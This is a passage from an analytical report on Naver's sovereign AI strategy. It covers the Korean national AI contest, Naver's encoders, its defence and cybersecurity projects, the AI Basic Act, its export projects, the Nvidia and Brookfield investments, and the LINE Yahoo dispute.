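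His standard is still the better one for most buyers. A hospital needs to know where its records are, who can change the software and how quickly it could switch suppliers, and none of that depends on who first trained the encoder. But the right to switch is of little use unless someone can build an alternative. It makes sense for a public programme meant to develop that ability to require teams to do their own training, though the government should have said which parts of the model this covered.

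### Naver's own encoders

Naver answered the technical criticism on 23 June 2026 with a small model, HyperCLOVA X SEED 4B, and a vision encoder that it had trained from random starting weights. Naver's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026) describes the method. The company first trained the encoder to match images with Korean and English text, using about 30 billion image-text samples. It then attached a language model to train the encoder to pick out details such as small print, and discarded that model afterwards. It trained a separate audio encoder on roughly 1,000 hours of speech.

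The new model is half the size of Naver's older 8-billion-parameter one but beat it on every image, document and video benchmark in the comparison. These results do not show how much the encoder contributed. The biggest gain, 51.7 points, was on a visual mathematics test, and Naver credits it to extra training in step-by-step reasoning. Naver's model scored higher than Qwen's model of similar size on that test (66.6 to 62.8) but lower on reading documents (92.9 to 95.0).

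The comparison of encoders on their own is more useful to Choi's argument. Naver reports that two widely used foreign encoders, SigLIP and DFN, scored close to zero on its Korean tests because their makers had trained them mostly on English. A camera system that has to read Korean signs needs a better encoder, but Alibaba or Google could add Korean images to its own training data.

Naver's stated principles changed quickly. In January it defended the borrowed encoder as good engineering. In June it wrote that a military customer could trust a model "only if it was built on your own technology rather than borrowed". Less than four months later, Bae told a forum that foreign models were compatible with sovereignty. Defence may well need stricter rules than an ordinary office, but the company has not said which uses those stricter rules would cover.

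### Cybersecurity and defence

On 3 September 2026 the ministry that had eliminated Naver from the main contest chose it to lead a sovereign AI project for cybersecurity. Naver Cloud's group of 32 companies and institutions beat one led by SK Telecom, which was still in the main contest, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026). The group plans to train two models on about 830 terabytes of data, some of it from operators of critical infrastructure, and test them in seven sectors, including energy, finance and defence.

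The choice supports Choi's claim that the January result was a poor measure of Naver's ability. It also helps explain why the company could forgo another attempt at the main contest. The government is lending the cybersecurity group up to 256 processors, while Naver is contributing 4,000 of its own.

The model based on HyperCLOVA X will specialise in defending networks, and the one based on LG's EXAONE in attacking them. Defenders need to know how attacks work, but a model that finds weaknesses in a power company's network would be just as useful to a criminal who stole it. Neither edition of Naver's safety framework sets a limit on a model's offensive cyber skills.

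Naver Cloud has also set up a defence AI team and sent engineers to adapt its systems on site, according to *Naver speeds up defense AI push, flags data and procurement hurdles* (Chiang, 2026). At a seminar for military officials in September, Yoo Kyung-bum, who runs Naver Cloud's defence business, called sovereign AI a condition of survival. He proposed starting with logistics, training and administration, where the military already has data and can measure results.

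His colleague Sung Nak-ho described a much more ambitious use of AI. 최 reports that Sung presented a simulation in which AI controlled a drone's route and manoeuvres, and said Naver Cloud was already testing the technology on real aircraft. He did not name the aircraft or say who was running the tests. These statements come from Naver Cloud's managers, while Choi's own case for sovereign AI has been about search, culture and small businesses.

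### The contest without Naver

No team had won the main contest by early December 2026. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage are in the third stage. The ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027, according to Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, although a report six days earlier had said the decision would come at the end of 2026.

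The second stage led to another dispute. The start-up Motif Technologies had taken the open place, and its model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an international benchmark, ahead of Upstage at 37, SK Telecom at 35 and LG at 31. The ministry still eliminated Motif in August, and the company demanded the detailed scores, as Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*.

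The scoring explains how this could happen. The index was worth only 25 points, and Motif scored about 2.4 points above the average on it, according to 서 (2026) in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*. The first and last teams were 5 points apart on user ratings alone, as 안 (2026) reports in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*, and the ministry said Motif was weaker on usability. 서 reports that the ministry had raised the points for independence and usability from 10 to 15 after the first stage.

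The government now doubts that the contest can meet its original goal. It plans to start a separate project in March 2027 to build a frontier model, with 4.7 trillion won of public investment. Of that, 3.9 trillion would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors and the rest would pay for training data, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). Companies will have to match the state's money. Ryu said the contestants had told the ministry that competing at the frontier would take this kind of pooled effort. He also admitted that the contest had left a stigma on the companies it eliminated. The government plans to choose participants through open applications, so Naver may get another chance.

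### What Choi asks of the government

Choi's clearest policy requests are about AI data centres. In a ten-minute speech at the APEC business summit in Gyeongju on 29 October 2025, she asked for larger tax incentives for the centres, simpler administrative procedures and looser rules on where companies may build. Naver's *AI is a tool that delicately interconnects the digital ecosystem* (2025) reports that she also welcomed a special law the government and parliament were preparing for the industry. She called data centres essential infrastructure for AI that benefits everyone.

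Naver builds and runs data centres, so it would gain directly from the measures Choi listed. Its foreign rivals would gain too. The measures would make it cheaper for Amazon, whose head of Amazon Web Services spoke in the same session, to build in Korea. They would give the country more computing power without necessarily giving Koreans more say over it. Bae made much the same point a year later, when he said that anyone with land, electricity and capital can build a data centre, and that experience in running a cloud is harder to get.

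Choi acknowledged that data centres raise power and environmental problems and called for a collective effort to solve them. In Naver's summary, she does not say what the industry would contribute. That is a serious gap in a request for public money and lighter siting rules, because the people who live near a badly sited data centre bear much of the harm.

At the German business conference in October 2026, Choi discussed small firms with Roland Busch, the head of Siemens. She argued that one company's gains from AI will raise a whole industry's productivity only if the company's suppliers can use AI too, 박 reports. She advised companies to gather the information scattered across paper files and employees' computers, keep it accurate, and control who can see it. She said they should then check whether AI has cut waiting times or repetitive work, because producing more reports does not prove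 that productivity has risen, according to Jo (2026), in *[APK 2026] Siemens, Naver CEOs push industrial AI beyond pilot projects*.

This is sensible, but it would require little of the government. She did add that as AI takes on more work, the people who check its results and make the judgments matter more. That principle also appears in Korean law.

### The AI Basic Act

The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, mainly requires companies like Naver to tell users when a service uses generative AI and to label what it produces. Companies have stricter duties for "high-impact" AI in fields such as nuclear safety, health care, hiring and lending, where they must manage risks, keep people in charge, explain results as far as technically possible, and keep records. The maximum fine is 30 million won, a little over $20,000, which is trivial for a company of Naver's size.

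The Act also sets safety duties for developers of very large models, and the government's decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations in training. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. At that rate, a 32-billion-parameter model would reach the threshold only after about 520 trillion tokens, far more than developers normally use. The 500-billion-parameter model that Naver was developing in June would reach it after about 33 trillion tokens if it used every parameter on every token. Most models that large use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so Naver's will probably stay below the threshold. The law is therefore unlikely to replace the loss-of-control reviews that Naver left out of ASF 2.0.

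Companies are still unsure which AI systems count as high-impact and who is responsible for them. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports criticism that the AI Basic Act does not clearly assign duties. Critics also say it lacks adequate procedures for deciding liability and compensating victims when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident. Naver would face that problem if its shopping agent began placing orders and bought the wrong item.

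Choi does not appear to have said anything publicly about the Act. Ha Jung-woo, Naver's former AI head, now has a large say in the Act's future as standing vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, but he speaks for the government, not for Choi. On 6 November 2026 he chaired the meeting at which the committee decided to amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, according to 김 (2026), *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*.

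The committee also wants separate legislation for defence and national security, which the Act does not cover. Naver borrowed the Act's definition of high-impact AI for ASF 2.0, so under a literal reading, neither the law nor Naver's framework would put a military drone in its strictest category.

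## Selling sovereign AI abroad, the Nvidia partnership and the LINE Yahoo dispute

Naver also sells sovereign AI to other countries. At the Jeju forum in July 2024, Choi said Naver wanted to use what it had learned from building a native-language model to help "many countries around the world" secure their own, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Only Sovereign AI Survives... Local Champions Succeed Globally*. The likely buyers are governments and companies that want to rely less on American suppliers but can't yet train a large model themselves.

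A buyer's control depends on what it buys. Naver can train a model with a local partner and hand over the weights. It can install its cloud as a closed network inside the customer's own data centre, as The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud's First Step with 'Sovereign AI' in Saudi Arabia* describes. It can also rent out processors in its data centre at Sejong, south of Seoul. Naver is expanding that centre partly to meet sovereign AI demand from Asia and the Middle East.

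That last option is an odd fit for sovereign AI, because a Thai ministry that rented machines in Sejong would be sending its data abroad, to a supplier that could cut it off. Naver Cloud says sovereignty also depends on being able to build, run and control AI that suits a country's language and rules, according to Money Today's *Thai 'LLM' Development Completed…Naver AI Exports to Expand* (2026). That is true, but a ministry renting machines abroad would give up some of that control too.

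### Thailand

The Thai project comes closest to what Choi promised. In May 2025 Naver Cloud signed a memorandum with the Thai cloud company SIAM.AI to build a Thai language model and an AI agent for tourism. Choi attended the signing with Lee Hae-jin and two Nvidia managers, according to a photo caption in Daum's *Naver Cloud teams up with Siam AI to develop Thai-language LLM*. According to Developing Telecoms' *Naver promotes sovereign AI for Thai market*, SIAM.AI supplied the Thai text and processors, and Naver Cloud its experience of building models.

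The work became a paid contract, which Naver Cloud completed at the end of 2025. Money Today calls it Naver's first paid sovereign AI project in Southeast Asia, but doesn't give the price. The partners released the model as open source, so Thai organisations can run and adapt it without asking Naver.

NAVER had also promised to share enough expertise for Thailand to develop and operate models independently. The best evidence that it kept this promise would be SIAM.AI training the next model alone. A team that knows how to build models will stay useful for much longer than a finished model, which will be out of date within a year or two.

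### Saudi Arabia

Naver's biggest foreign project is in Saudi Arabia, and most of it has little to do with language models. In October 2023 the Saudi municipal affairs ministry hired Naver to build and operate "digital twins" of Riyadh, Mecca, Medina, Jeddah and Dammam over five years. A digital twin is a detailed 3D model of a city, linked to live data, that planners can use to see where a flood would spread or a new tower would block the sun. Naver says its mapping is accurate to about 10 centimetres.

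By June 2025 Naver had completed the first version for Mecca, Medina and Jeddah, covering 920,000 buildings. According to Naver (2025), Saudi public bodies led the project and Naver provided technical support. Naver signed a contract for the second phase in May 2026 but has not disclosed its value or when Riyadh and Dammam will be finished. Lee (2026) reports in *Naver wins Saudi approval for national digital twin platform* that the Saudi digital government authority approved the platform in August as the national standard for local governments, and that the ministry urged them to give it priority.

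The system works and has official backing, but it has not yet brought in much money. Naver's enterprise revenue, which includes the Saudi work, rose from 150.0 billion won in the third quarter of 2025 to only 153.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *네이버, 사우디 진출 3년 차…‘중동 결실’이냐 ‘가능성 확인’이냐*. An industry expert quoted there praised the technology but said their understanding was that Saudi budgets were slow to arrive. Naver partly credited the Saudi project for its overseas growth in the third quarter of 2026, but gave no separate figure.

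In 2025, the same ministry's housing company and Naver Cloud formed a joint venture called Naver Innovation. In October 2026, it began a nationwide trial of Balady+, a map app that competes with Google Maps in Arabic and English. A full launch is likely in the first half of 2027, according to *네이버, 사우디 지도앱 '발라디 플러스' 시범 서비스 시작* (정, 2026).

The other Saudi plans are much less certain. Naver agreed to work on Arabic language models with Aramco Digital, part of the state oil company, in March 2024, and with the Korean chip designer Rebellions in February 2025. Money Today found no further progress on the second agreement. Naver Innovation signed eight more memoranda, including one with Meta, at a Riyadh trade fair in September 2026 (현, 2026, *네이버, 사우디서 MOU 8건…예약·결제에 우주까지 '슈퍼앱' 확장*).

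Choi told investors in August 2026 that Naver was in "very concrete discussions" about data centres and cloud partnerships in the Middle East. A month later, Naver Cloud said that nothing had been decided about the Saudi data centre. Yet Naver was already advertising a sovereign AI cloud "currently under construction" in Saudi Arabia on its regional website, as Shin (2026) reports in *Naver Expands Its AI Footprint in Saudi Arabia*.

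Choi's argument about diversity is also harder to apply in Saudi Arabia. She worries about a few companies giving everyone the same answers. An Arabic model controlled by the Saudi state could give Saudis answers that are less American but just as uniform, and they would have little power to object. Naver's contracts there are mostly with the government, and government control of a model is not the same as public control.

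### Japan and the stalled agreements

Naver's business in Japan is commercially stronger, but it is not sovereign AI in any strict sense, because Japanese customers are buying a good service from a foreign group. LINE WORKS, Naver Cloud's workplace messaging service, has led Japan's market for paid business chat for eight years, and the company behind it also sells an AI system that answers phone calls.

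Several other announcements came to nothing. Naver Cloud told Money Today that it had no continuing work under its agreements in Indonesia and the Philippines because both sides' priorities had changed. A planned 40-megawatt data centre in Morocco has not progressed either.

| Project | Agreement | Working result | Control of data and model | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai language model | Memorandum, then paid contract | Model completed in 2025 | Thai partner supplied data; model is open source | Amount undisclosed |
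| Saudi digital twins | Contracts for two phases | Three cities | Saudi bodies lead; ownership not specified | No separate figure |
| Saudi map app | Joint venture | Trial since October 2026 | Joint venture runs it; ownership not specified | None reported |
| Saudi data centre | Talks and memoranda | None | Undecided | None |
| LINE WORKS in Japan | Ordinary customer contracts | In wide use | Naver's group runs the service | No separate figure |
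| Indonesia, Philippines, Morocco | Memoranda or plans | None | Never settled | None |

Naver's efforts to sell sovereign AI abroad have produced one completed language model in more than two years. That is a real result, but it does not yet show that there is a large market for sovereign AI.

### The deals with Nvidia and Brookfield

Nvidia, the American company that makes most of the world's AI processors, has been involved in these exports from early on. On 25 June 2024 Lee, Choi and Naver Cloud's chief executive, Kim Yu-won, met Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, at Nvidia's California headquarters. Naver said the aim was to combine Nvidia's hardware with its own ability to build large models from scratch, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Lee Hae-jin and Nvidia's Jensen Huang Met in the US*. Naver later described the Thai project as a direct result of these contacts. The two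 companies share an interest in such projects because every country that builds its own AI needs processors.

Around the APEC summit in October 2025, Nvidia agreed to supply 260,000 processors to South Korea by 2030. Naver secured 60,000 of them, more than any other Korean company, as 한 (2026) reports in *네이버-엔비디아, 초대형 AI 인프라 '동맹'*.

In June 2026 Naver and Nvidia announced a much larger plan for "AI factories", meaning data centres that train and run AI models for many customers. Naver would find and run the sites, Nvidia would supply processors and help find customers, and the two would share the risks and returns. They plan to start with 55 megawatts at Sejong in the first half of 2027, reach 200 megawatts in 2028 and eventually expand to a gigawatt.

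Naver announced the financing in July. Nvidia would pay $1 billion for about 4.5% of the company, and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield would provide up to $9 billion for infrastructure under an agreement that was not yet binding (Lee, 2026, *Nvidia invests $1 bil. in Naver for 4.5% stake*). Choi called the investments an important milestone and said Naver wanted to become a leading player in global AI infrastructure.

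Both deals have now closed. Brookfield signed its contract on 27 October, which met the condition for Nvidia's investment, and Nvidia paid on 6 November. It received about 4.13% of Naver, according to *엔비디아, 네이버 신주 인수대금 1조3412억원 납입⋯3대 주주로* (정, 2026). The stake shrank because the companies had fixed the investment in dollars and the share price in won. In July, $1 billion was worth 1.48 trillion won, enough for 7.24 million shares at 204,500 won each, but by November it was worth 1.34 trillion won, enough for 6.56 million.

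Brookfield will provide up to $9 billion, but the money will not go directly to Naver. Brookfield will set up a company to buy the processors and data centres and supply computing power to Naver Cloud, as 정 (2026) explains in *네이버, 브룩필드와 12조원 규모 AI 인프라 계약⋯엔비디아도 곧 3대 주주로*. This lets Naver expand without buying all the equipment itself, but a foreign investor's company will own much of Korea's "sovereign" infrastructure.

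The first big customer is foreign too. On 12 November Choi announced a contract worth about 2 trillion won with an American company that runs AI models for others. Naver's finance chief said the customer would use about 20 megawatts, more than a third of the capacity due to open first, according to 정 (2026), in *네이버 "2조원 규모 AI 인프라 계약⋯물류 자회사 설립, 배송 경쟁력 강화*. The contract is good business and could help pay for computing that Koreans use, but Korean hospitals and ministries can't use those 20 megawatts while the American company is using them.

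### Is this a new foreign dependence?

Nvidia's 4.13% stake is the least worrying part of the partnership. It makes Nvidia Naver's third-largest shareholder, ahead of Lee Hae-jin at about 3.8%, but it is too small to let Nvidia direct the company, and South Korea's national pension fund owns 9.49%. Naver's dependence on Nvidia's processors matters more. It goes back years, and the expansion will increase it. Nvidia could not easily take back processors already running in Sejong, but it could delay the next shipment, and an American export ban could block it.

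The biggest change is to HyperCLOVA X, which Naver is advancing by fine-tuning Nvidia's open model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, with its own data, according to NVIDIA (2026). Naver repeated in July that HyperCLOVA X models would be based on Nemotron. In January, the science ministry had eliminated Naver from the national contest over a borrowed encoder that probably made up about 2% of its model. Fine-tuning Nemotron would involve far more borrowing, because HyperCLOVA X's language and reasoning abilities would start from Nvidia's weights.

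Naver is unlikely to lose access to Nemotron, because it can keep and modify its own copy of the open weights. The greater risk is that its engineers gradually lose the skill of training models from scratch. A Korean industry source quoted in *네이버, 엔비디아 기술로 AI 고도화* (김, 2026) warned that Naver's own model technology could weaken, and said the companies needed to settle who owns the weights they produce together.

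Nvidia also presents these models as a basis for sovereign AI in Europe and the Middle East. But a Saudi ministry could download Nemotron directly and hire anyone to adapt it. Naver would be selling its data, engineering and experience of running large services. These may well be worth buying, but the customer would still depend on an American base model.

Lee Hae-jin has come closest to answering the objection. In June he said the alliance would offer regions and countries a concrete way to build their own AI. In July he said Naver did not want one or two groups to dominate the internet or AI, and would work with companies that shared its dream of many AIs coexisting, according to 정 (2026), in *이해진 "엔비디아·브룩필드, 네이버에 14.6조원 투자⋯새로운 도약 계기"*. Choi's quoted remarks on the deal are about growth, infrastructure and customers.

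Lee's answer works for the services that people see, because many local companies could use Nvidia's technology to build models that respond differently. But his answer does not work for the layers underneath, where the same supplier would provide the processors, much of the software and sometimes the base model. Naver is exchanging dependence on American AI services for a deeper dependence on one American supplier. That is probably a good trade for a company that needs computing power now, but it fits badly with Choi's warning about a world run by a few firms.

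### The LINE Yahoo dispute

Japan's government wanted to depend less on Naver, a foreign company. Naver's Japanese subsidiary launched the messaging app LINE in 2011, and the app now has about 100 million monthly users in the country. Since October 2023, LINE has belonged to LY Corporation, often called LINE Yahoo, which was formed when LINE merged with Yahoo Japan. In 2024 the holding company A Holdings owned nearly two-thirds of LY, and Naver and the Japanese group SoftBank each owned half of A Holdings.

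In autumn 2023, malware infected the computer of an employee at a Naver Cloud contractor. LINE's former internal systems still shared a staff login system with Naver Cloud, so the attackers could get from one network into the other. LY disclosed the breach in November. It first counted about 440,000 leaked records on users, business partners and employees, and later raised the figure to about 520,000. It said it had found no leak of chat messages or credit card details.

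Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications issued administrative guidance to LY on 5 March 2024. Such guidance is formally a request, but regulated companies rarely ignore it. The ministry objected that LY relied heavily on Naver's systems and supervised Naver poorly as a contractor. It asked LY to separate the systems and to have its parent companies review their capital relationship, reasoning that LY would struggle to discipline a contractor that was also one of its owners. LY's reply did not satisfy the ministry, which issued guidance again on 16 April and asked for a report by 1 July.

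On Naver's earnings call on 3 May, Choi said it was very unusual for a government to request a change in shareholdings through administrative guidance. She said Naver would decide based on its medium- and long-term business strategy, and that it might lose some of its revenue from providing infrastructure to LY. Five days later, LY's chief executive said publicly that the company had asked Naver to review the shareholding. LY also gave outside directors a majority on its board, and the board's only Korean member, who had led LINE's development, stepped down.

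Many Koreans saw this as an attempt to take a successful company away from its founder. On 10 May the South Korean science ministry expressed regret that Naver had felt pressure to sell, and the president's office promised to act firmly against any unfair treatment. President Yoon Suk Yeol raised the matter with Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in Seoul on 26 May. Yoon said he did not see the guidance as a demand that Naver sell, and Kishida said it was about reviewing security.

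The pressure then eased. LY reported on 1 July that its parent companies thought it would be difficult to change the shareholding in the short term. Choi told a parliamentary committee the next day that Naver was not considering a sale in the short term, but she did not rule out a later one. LY promised to finish separating its systems from Naver's by March 2026, nine months earlier than first planned. Naver does not appear to have sold its stake since.

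### Japan's reasoning and Naver's sales pitch

The ministry's argument was similar to Naver Cloud's advice to customers, which is to keep sensitive data under local control because a foreign supplier's access is a risk even if the supplier means well. Naver Cloud's strict definition of sovereign AI, which requires full ownership and control, would also give Japan a reason to ask about Naver's shareholding.

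Bae Seong-jun's later definition, based on decision rights, points to a better remedy. The attackers got in through a shared login system, so separating the systems would close that route even if Naver kept its whole stake, whereas selling every share would not. The ministry therefore had a stronger case for requesting separate systems than for raising the issue of Naver's shareholding. Its concern about supervision was still fair, though a more independent board and a contract that lets LY replace Naver would address much of it.

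Choi's May remarks were about the stake and Naver's business, and she did not compare the dispute with sovereign AI. Korean commentators did connect the two, but many treated the dispute as a threat to Korea's own digital sovereignty. They were mistaken about whose data was involved, because most of the users whose privacy the ministry was responsible for were in Japan.

Naver's foreign customers have more reason to study the case. In Saudi Arabia, Naver Cloud part-owns Naver Innovation and also supplies its technology, the same combination that worried the Japanese ministry. The Saudi side should make sure it controls the login systems, can see who has accessed its data, and can change suppliers without losing its maps. Thailand has less to worry about, because anyone there can run the finished model without giving Naver any access.
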